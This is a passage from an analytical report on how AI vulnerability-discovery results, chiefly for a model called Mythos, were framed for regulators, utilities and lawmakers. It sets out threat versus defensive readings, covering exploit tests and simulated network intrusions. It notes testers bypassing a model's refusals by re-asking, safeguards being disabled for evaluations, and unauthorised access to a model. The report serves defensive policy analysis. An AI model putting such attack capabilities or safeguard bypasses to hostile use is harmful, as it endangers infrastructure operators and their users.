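In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury addressed the same concern in a public joint statement on 15 May, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They too spoke of a step change and of faster, more disruptive attacks, but they told firms to take active steps, from board-level governance to containing an attack in progress. Small lenders that would not be invited to a private meeting could also read the statement. A US regulator gave banks a similar message in a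 risk report that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised in May. The regulator warned about AI-enabled attacks but expected banks that patch promptly and use AI to watch for vulnerabilities to cope better with them.

### Bulletins to water utilities and California's public bodies

On 16 April, WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, sent its members a bulletin titled *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) and subtitled "The AI Inflection Point in Vulnerability Management". DARPA had used a similar phrase for a defensive success, but WaterISAC used it to introduce a warning. It told members that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days and that the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack had collapsed to hours. The claim about time came from two security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS, rather than from Anthropic's findings, and later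 in the bulletin WaterISAC gives the time as "hours or days".

The bulletin is otherwise fairly careful. It describes Mythos as a change in the speed and scale of existing threats, not as a new kind of attack. It quotes Rob T. Lee of SANS, who complained that most commentary was either "we're all going to die" or "this is just marketing", and that neither helped a security chief who needed a plan. It also says that water utilities in particular should care because they rely heavily on old equipment and software.

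In its bulletin, WaterISAC asked members only to read a strategy briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance. The briefing was written for chief information security officers, and a small water company may not have one. The bulletin left out the share of flaws that had no patch. It also didn't mention that Glasswing's named partners included no water utility, a fact that would show readers whether they could use the tool themselves.

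On 28 April, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) issued a longer document for the state's public bodies, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). It covers the risks first, then the defensive uses, then recommended steps with deadlines. It advises agencies to immediately secure privileged accounts, replace default passwords and make fewer administrative systems reachable from the internet. Within 30 to 90 days, they should patch critical flaws faster, divide their networks to contain intruders and improve their software inventories. None of these steps requires Mythos, and nearly all would have been good advice a year earlier.

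Cal-CSIC noted that Anthropic had tested the model "under controlled conditions", a detail many accounts left out. It misdated the release to 14 April instead of 7 April, which is harmless. More seriously, it wrote that attackers "increasingly use advanced AI models, like Claude Mythos, to scale cyberattacks". An agency head could conclude from this that criminals already had the model. The only misuse of Mythos in the document is a report that three people had gained unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic had since revoked their access. Like WaterISAC, the centre left out the figure for unpatched flaws, though it acknowledged that public bodies are slow to install patches because shutting down their systems affects the public.

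Neither audience had much chance of using Mythos for defence that spring. On 21 April Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which advises infrastructure operators, couldn't use the model either, though some other agencies could. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo said in SecureWorld's article that Glasswing's partners had no specialised expertise in industrial equipment, and that "There is no 'Windows Update' for a water pump". On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so and acknowledged that power, water and health care had not been well represented at first.

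### The letter from 35 House members

On 13 May, 35 members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The full text, published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026), is the most detailed request that any of these audiences produced. The members began with AI systems that can discover and exploit flaws on a scale that existing processes can't handle. They then asked Cairncross's office to lead work on seven things:

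1. A plan for handling large numbers of AI-generated reports, including how to check them, remove duplicates, decide which are urgent and advise customers when no patch is available.
2. A protected list of the software components that critical systems depend on most, without publishing what the members called a target map for adversaries.
3. Help with finding and fixing flaws, including cheap or free access to AI models for open-source maintainers and help for infrastructure operators in testing and installing patches.
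4. Rules for sensitive findings, covering what to publish, what to share only with trusted defenders and what to keep in government channels.
5. A voluntary scheme under which AI companies give vetted defenders, including CISA, early access to new models.
6. A process for noticing sudden jumps in what AI models can do, and plans for emergencies such as the theft of a model.
7. A list of legal barriers that Congress might need to remove.

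They wanted a briefing for staff within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

Most of these requests are about repair, and the third covers the last step between finding a flaw and protecting users. The members named reasons operators fall behind, such as old systems, small security teams and operational constraints, and suggested temporary protections where a patch has to wait. In the other presentations, the advice to operators had mostly been to patch faster. The sixth request includes a measure of the computing needed to produce each useful vulnerability, exploit or patch, which would help show whether a given model favours attackers or defenders.

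In their seventh request, the members asked whether existing law is sufficient when an attack is imminent, ordinary patching isn't feasible and "involuntary patching may be necessary". A water company that delays updates for safety reasons might find this the most alarming sentence in the document, although the members raised the idea as a defensive measure.

In their footnotes, the members cited Anthropic's two texts of 7 April for the findings. To show that regulators were examining the threat to banks, they cited a Reuters story about the meeting with Bessent and Powell, so a private meeting known mainly through unnamed sources became part of the argument for a federal plan. They cited Axios' story about CISA beside the request to give CISA access, a rare case where a single reported fact leads directly to a specific demand.

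They misreported one point in Anthropic's account, writing that the company had withheld details about its disclosure process because most of the flaws were unpatched. Anthropic had published the process and withheld details of the flaws, as the process requires. They also made the situation look somewhat more urgent by giving the figure of more than 99% unpatched without mentioning the queue for human review, and by calling thousands of flaws "high-severity" without mentioning that the contractors had checked only 198 reports.

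In *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, a press release from Rep. Bob Latta's office, the two lawmakers who led the letter emphasized different things. Latta, an Ohio Republican, began with the threat from attackers, saying, "America's adversaries are not waiting for us to figure this out." He named China and said that bad actors would look for ways to use similar tools. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, first said the tools had "enormous potential to help us find and fix dangerous software vulnerabilities" and listed hospitals, banks, utilities and schools as the places to protect.

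This is an example of emphasis framing in which almost everything else is the same, including the facts, the document and the date. The difference narrows as each statement goes on. Latta ended by asking for coordination, access and support for American defenders, and Matsui ended her sentence about finding and fixing flaws by saying this should happen before adversaries use them. Both wanted the same plan, but Latta cited the threat as a reason for urgency, while Matsui cited the benefit as a reason for investment.

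Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing the same day, with a similar result. According to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), an anonymous committee aide said the briefing reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies use advanced models to find and patch flaws before adversaries exploit them. Members also asked about competition with China, and about state governments and water systems with few resources. The aide saw the demonstration as a reason to give the government access, though it could also have led members to demand restrictions. But the aide was describing the event on behalf of a committee that already wanted civilian agencies to have such tools, and one aide can't speak for every member.

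### The hearing of 4 June

The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a public hearing three weeks later, two days after President Trump signed an executive order on access to advanced models. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The witnesses came from Google's threat intelligence group, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by leading AI companies), the software security company Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. None of them represented Anthropic or ran a power station or waterworks.

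The chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said in his opening statement that such a model was "a powerful defensive advantage" in the right hands and "a weapon" in the wrong hands. He then turned to threats, describing a Chinese state hacker inside the power grid and water systems, the risk that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and the spread of cheap Chinese models.

Ogles did not name Mythos, but he clearly meant it when he described a model "judged too dangerous to release publicly" and shared with roughly 50 large companies. That number was two days out of date and left out an expansion that had added more power and water organisations. He also did not mention how many flaws remained unpatched. His main request was for CISA to turn early access to AI models into guidance and repairs for infrastructure operators, and he promised that the subcommittee would watch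 how well the agency did so.

### Headline, order or request

No one surveyed these audiences about what they remembered. The best available evidence is what they repeated or asked for afterwards, which can be compared with how each presentation was structured.

| Presentation | Record | Heading | Emphasis at the start | Main action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, 7 April | Full text | Securing critical software for the AI era | A defensive project | Industry and governments join the effort |
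| Bank meeting, 7 April | Press reports and brief official comments | None published | Unknown | Defend bank systems, reportedly with Mythos |
| WaterISAC, 16 April | Full text | The AI inflection point in vulnerability management | The number of flaws found | Read a strategy briefing |
| California, 28 April | Full text | Anthropic Claude Mythos | Risk of misuse | Secure accounts, patch faster |
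| House letter, 13 May | Full text | A plan to coordinate AI-discovered vulnerabilities (press release) | AI that finds and exploits flaws | A federal plan for reports, access and patches |
| House hearing, 4 June | Transcript | The AI security landscape | Threats to infrastructure | CISA turns model access into repairs |

Whether an account began with the threat or the defensive opportunity seems to have mattered least. Anthropic began with a defensive project, while the House members and California's officials began with the danger, but all of them asked for faster repair. Headlines mattered more to outsiders. Axios' *Scoop: Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) and MeriTalk, a trade publication, covered the same House letter. MeriTalk's article opens with a coming surge of vulnerability reports. Readers who stopped at the headline would remember either an attack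 or a backlog, but both articles reported the requests for defensive access and help with patching, so anyone who read further could learn much the same things.

When people who had to act retold the briefing, they preserved the requested action best. The committee aide, Latta, Matsui and Ogles all returned to giving defenders access or getting flaws fixed. Their jobs may also explain this. A lawmaker can press an agency for a plan and a bank can check its own systems, so each might have settled on a defensive task however the briefing was written.

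Some people took the defensive announcement as a warning. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that Glasswing should give company leaders a sense of urgency, "not reassurance", because if Anthropic thought this model too dangerous to release, weaker models that anyone could use were probably already doing harm. Ogles's phrase about a model too dangerous for the public relies on the same inference. Anthropic could fill its announcement with partners and credits, but its decision to withhold the model strongly framed the model as a threat, and was simple enough to fit in a headline.

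Phrases also took on different meanings with different audiences. Carlini and colleagues had used the phrase "watershed moment" to argue for a coordinated defence. At a conference on 14 May, MeriTalk reported, Paul Lyons, a senior cyber policy official at the Pentagon, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" and said that it would change warfare. He may have chosen the words independently.

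After the June hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) presented the event as being about national competition in AI, and its headline mentioned neither attack nor repair. Pillsbury, a law firm writing for corporate clients, concluded from the same hearing that companies should include their use of AI in their cyber and privacy risk programmes.

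## The case for presenting the results as a threat

Most audiences for the Mythos briefings heard about the danger and the defensive use together. Some analysts and officials think the danger should come first, because an attacker can use a new ability at once while repairs take months. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, made this case for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about a week after Anthropic's announcement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, told policymakers in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model as a national security risk. Combined, their arguments have four premises:

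1. Finding flaws and building exploits are getting cheap together.
2. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to close many.
3. Critical infrastructure runs old software that is hard to patch.
4. Models as capable as Mythos will soon reach hostile users.

If all four hold, a list of newly discovered flaws is mainly a warning about future attacks, even if the people who compiled it meant to help defenders.

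### Exploits got cheaper along with discovery

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap favoured defenders. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had largely closed this gap.

The researchers' clearest evidence compares how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced working exploits 181 times and got partial control of the program another 29 times.

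The models were attacking a test program that imitated one part of Firefox. It lacked the browser's other layers of protection, including the sandbox, which normally limits what a compromised page can do. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed all the flaws for the next version. The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws, and Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Mythos was clearly much better than Opus 4.6 at one difficult step of an attack, but the test doesn't show that it could take over the computer of someone using an up-to-date Firefox.

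In a broader test, the researchers ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Finding flaws and building exploits with Mythos was cheap and needed little skill. One exploit for the Linux operating system, built from flaws that were already public, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

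Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained Mythos specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. If they are right, an AI company can't easily build a model that writes excellent patches but is useless to attackers, so it has to rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted access to prevent misuse.

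IAPS also cites data from a website that tracks exploits. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The trend is probably real, but the last figure may exaggerate it. If the site groups flaws by disclosure date, the April 2026 average would include only flaws that attackers used quickly, because slower attacks would not have happened yet.

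### From an exploit to a whole intrusion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of its simulations, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

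The Last Ones had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown.

AISI then built harder simulations with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

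| AISI report | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial) | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
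| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and about 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

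Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models in the December test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but it had no security team and no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software had no updates from September 2026 or later. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details.

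Tests on real products show a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold. A model can meet this threshold by building working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets.

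### Why one unrepaired flaw can be enough

Goldstein repeats an old security industry saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Discovering more flaws could make the defender's position worse. Suppose a hospital has a 99% chance of fixing each serious flaw in its systems before anyone uses it. If attackers know of *n* such flaws, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 18% with 20 flaws and about 87% with 200, even though the hospital's staff are equally careful in both cases.

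The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally useful to attackers and that each is closed independently of the others. Both assumptions are too simple, because many flaws are useless to attackers, and a hospital that switches off an old server closes all of that server's flaws at once. But the calculation explains why people who hold this view worry about the growing number of known flaws even when most of them get fixed.

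Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so other organisations mostly faced crude automated scans. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he thinks cheap AI agents end this protection because attackers can use them to search any organisation's forgotten web pages and custom-built programs. A small water company could then no longer rely on being too obscure to attract skilled attacks. Murphy and Stone's argument about the shortage of trained attackers raises the same concern.

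### Old software in power and water systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, told Goldstein that models like Mythos make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure". He said power plants and water systems have often gone years without updates because their parts have to keep working together and one failure can set off others. He thinks this is very hard to change.

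IAPS supports the point with a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial equipment. Only 15% installed patches on such equipment at least monthly, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. The obstacles mentioned included a lack of staff or expertise (48%) and concern about downtime (47%). The sample is small and TXOne has a commercial interest in the findings, but they fit the reasons for delay that NIST describes.

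Finding more vulnerabilities won't help secure equipment that its makers no longer support. IAPS also noted in the spring that Project Glasswing seemed to leave out the big manufacturers of industrial controls, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. These companies would have to write many of the patches.

Slow patching makes a plant vulnerable, but an attacker still has to reach the controls. The best evidence that a model could reach them is AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, which the newer version of Mythos completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, the simulation had no defenders, and the attacker started inside the network. No test has shown a model shutting down a real plant, but in November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap".

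### How soon hostile users get similar models

Anthropic could keep Mythos away from most people because the company runs it on its own computers. But the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can run a copy, remove the safeguards and keep using it even if the developer changes its mind about releasing it.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In a data analysis dated 16 October 2026 and listed on its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and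 models, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has grown.

A lag of six to seven months from Mythos's announcement would end in October or November 2026, close to IAPS's spring forecast that Chinese models could match Mythos by November or sooner. But the lag is an average over past models, and AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

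In a second Epoch AI study, from 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes these fixes before users receive the update that contains them. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Attackers have long worked out flaws from patches, as NIST warned in 2006, but in this study a model that anyone can download did so.

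Safeguards on these models are weak. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the cyberattack tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The models are also cheap to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was considerably worse at it.

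Goldstein expects attempts to contain the technology to fail even without open models, because companies leak code and rivals catch up within months. The second reason is stronger, since leaked code isn't much use without a model's weights, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had equalled Mythos's first score on The Last Ones by May.

### What people who stress the threat want done

Hendrycks proposed no remedy in Goldstein's article, but IAPS proposes many. It wants the US government to test models' hacking abilities itself and to keep statistics on AI-related attacks. It asks for money to find and fix flaws in open-source software, a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, and restored funding for the body that shares threat information among state and local governments. It also wants to maintain export controls on the advanced chips that adversaries would need to train and run such models.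 Apart from the export controls, most of these proposals would suit someone who saw the discoveries mainly as a chance to repair software.

British officials have focused on what organisations should do for themselves. In April, UK ministers told business leaders to plan for AI abilities to increase rapidly over the next year. After the December test, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch flaws within hours, not days.

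A plant that patches four times a year can't do that. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or taking them offline. Roth wants to go further and remove any feature, connection or supplier access that an organisation can't justify. This would protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, but a water company that monitors remote pumps over the internet would have to pay people to visit them.

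People who present the results as a threat disagree about whether restricting models is worthwhile. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the time for it has passed. He thinks a joint warning in June suggests that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which gives restriction some value even if it lasts only months. Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called on 5 December for a global agreement and asked developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

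### Test results and defended operators

The main objection to the threat case is that finding a flaw in source code, or winning in a test network, differs from attacking a defended operator, where an intruder also has to evade a security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged that the December result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

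Detection could matter a great deal, because defenders may need to catch an intruder only once, which reverses the saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of the 32 steps in AISI's test The Last Ones. The intruder would then finish only about 3% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of detection at each step, because AISI's tests had no defenders.

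Some people who present the results as a threat ignore this gap. Goldstein wrote that 99% of the zero-days Mythos found "remained undefended", but Anthropic had said only that they were unpatched. A company may still protect an unpatched program with a firewall, a security team and a network that keeps intruders away from it. Goldstein also repeated an unnamed company founder's view that Mythos can stay hidden in a network indefinitely, but neither Anthropic's exploit tests nor AISI's simulations measured this.

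Those who present the results as a threat reply that many operators are not well defended. Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The tests have also become harder. In April, critics could point out that Mythos had beaten only a weak network with planted flaws, but by December models were beating a much stronger network with no planted flaws. That network ran Windows, whose source code isn't public, so the objection about source code is also weaker.

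Roth adds that noticing an intruder isn't enough, because an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour, and some AI-assisted intrusions go from entry to data theft in minutes. This is a good reply for small organisations with nobody on duty at night. It is weaker for a company with a staffed security team, because GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours, and Help Net Security notes that current AI attack tools give up stealth for speed.

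### What the position needs to be true

The case for presenting the results as a threat depends on there being attackers who have the motive but have lacked the skill. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* reports that Google has disrupted a campaign that used an AI-developed zero-day exploit, so some criminals clearly want such tools. Hendrycks's fear depends more specifically on there being groups that want to cut off a city's power or water and have so far lacked only the ability.

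The case also depends on models being able to succeed against monitored networks, or on enough important networks being unmonitored. AISI's simulations have not tested whether models can succeed against monitored networks. Haigh's assessment of British companies makes it plausible that enough important networks are unmonitored, but he was describing business networks in general, not power stations.

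Finally, the threat depends on hostile users getting capable models before operators have protected themselves. Critics dispute how large a jump Mythos was. Even if it was as large as Anthropic reported, a six-month lag before hostile users get comparable models would give a plant that patches every quarter two chances to install available fixes. The danger would then be greatest for flaws that still have no patch after those six months, and for connected equipment that nobody will ever patch.

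## The case for presenting the results as a defensive opportunity

People who present AI vulnerability discovery as a defensive opportunity mostly agree with those who present it as an attack threat about how capable the models are, but think software owners can use them sooner and better than attackers can. Six months is a long time for a company that can update its own software every week. Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of Firefox, made the case most boldly in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

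In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The flaws existed before AI found them, so discovery adds no new weakness and lets the owner remove an old one.
2. Owners have the source code, the tests and the engineers who know both, and they can scan a program before they release it.
3. One patch protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately.
4. Giving a powerful model to defenders first allows them to make repairs before attackers have anything similar.
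5. Checking new code before it ships keeps new flaws from replacing the old ones, so the total stock of flaws can shrink.

Organisations that repair their own code are the fairest test of whether AI vulnerability discovery is a defensive opportunity, because they control nearly every step from finding a flaw to releasing a patch.

### Firefox before and after Mythos

In February 2026 Mozilla was working through bugs that Anthropic had found in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent 112 reports, all of which described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 as a result. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that fuzzing usually catches some of the less serious kinds of bug the model found, but that the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

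Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos identified, about twelve times as many.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes that increase to both better models and much better ways of directing them. After the February reports, Mozilla built a system that assigned a file to each copy of a model, had it write and run a test to prove any flaw, and removed duplicates. Using this system, Opus 4.6 had already found an "impressive amount" of flaws before Mythos arrived. Mozilla doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell how much of the twelvefold increase came from Mythos.

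Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working exploit. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and generally doesn't try to exploit them, which is sensible for a defender because it leaves more time to fix them.

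Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, and 423 in April 2026. The 423 included the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself, using Mythos, other models and older methods such as fuzzing in about equal parts. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Two of the bugs Mozilla described publicly were 15 and 20 years old. Their age supports the claim that the danger was there all along, since a skilled attacker could have found either bug at any time. But discovery can also add risk, because each fix can lead attackers to a flaw that perhaps nobody had known about.

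Security researchers had previously reported several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same design weakness, and Mozilla had changed the design instead of fixing each one separately. In the logs, the models tried the same route many times without success. The engineers found this more rewarding than fixing more bugs, and it is good evidence that a defender can remove a whole type of flaw and not just individual examples.

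### Cloudflare, Google and the AI companies' customers

Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites and online services, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May. Cloudflare's team considered its false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The update doesn't give the number of bugs Cloudflare fixed. Cloudflare writes in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that it checked every vulnerability and made repairs where needed, but this doesn't show what share of the bugs it fixed.

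Cloudflare's method shows why an owner can get more out of a model than an outsider. Cloudflare ran about fifty AI agents at a time, each looking for one type of flaw in a small part of the code. Another agent then tried to disprove each finding. When a confirmed flaw was in shared code, more agents checked Cloudflare's other programs to see whether data from outside could reach the flaw, which an outsider without the code for those programs would have to guess.

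The company got worse results when it let the model write patches. A few fixed the original bug but broke something else without any obvious sign. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers also found this problem in their tests.

Software owners don't necessarily need Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells businesses a scanning tool called Claude Security, and in its first three weeks customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Anthropic doesn't report how severe these vulnerabilities were. It also doesn't report how many the tool found, so the fix rate can't be calculated.

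Google reported the largest numbers for a single product. Its Chrome 149 and 150 releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, including one that had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports that the previous 23 releases fixed 1,036 altogether. The average per release therefore rose from 45 to 536. Google uses AI to find bugs, sort reports and draft patches, and engineers review the changes. The total isn't a count of AI discoveries, because reports from outside researchers also increased. By March, Google had received more of them than in all of 2025.

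OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that between March and June, the company's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Software judged at least 500,000 others to be fixed, and OpenAI used this larger number in its graphic. The 70,000 is better evidence because a person looked at each one, but a "finding" could be anything from a serious vulnerability to a minor weakness.

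### Why owners moved faster than volunteers

By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says its business customers patched faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure.

A company's security team can send a finding directly to the engineer who wrote the code, who can fix it during paid working hours, whereas a volunteer maintainer has to handle a stranger's report in their free time.

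Firefox is open source too, so the important difference is staffing rather than secrecy. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Axios that when the first hundred or so reports arrived, Mozilla responded much as it would to a security incident and brought in several engineering teams (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Few projects can do that. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the year's new code.

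Software owners don't always have the source code to themselves. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can scan it just as Mozilla can. Mozilla had an advantage because it got the model early, knew the code, and could release fixes.

### How long a head start lasts

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos to a limited group so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The best evidence for this plan is Firefox, for which Mozilla released 271 fixes two weeks after the public first heard about the model.

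However, the plan is fragile. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's first result on The Last Ones, so a single company's restraint gave defenders only a short lead.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company offers approved defenders two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that block many security requests, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work. In OpenAI's test of requests for advanced work such as building exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% with Red.

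Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Their complaint is fair, but it applies mainly to people whose job is to imitate attackers. An owner who wants to find and patch flaws can usually do so without building an exploit, as Mozilla did.

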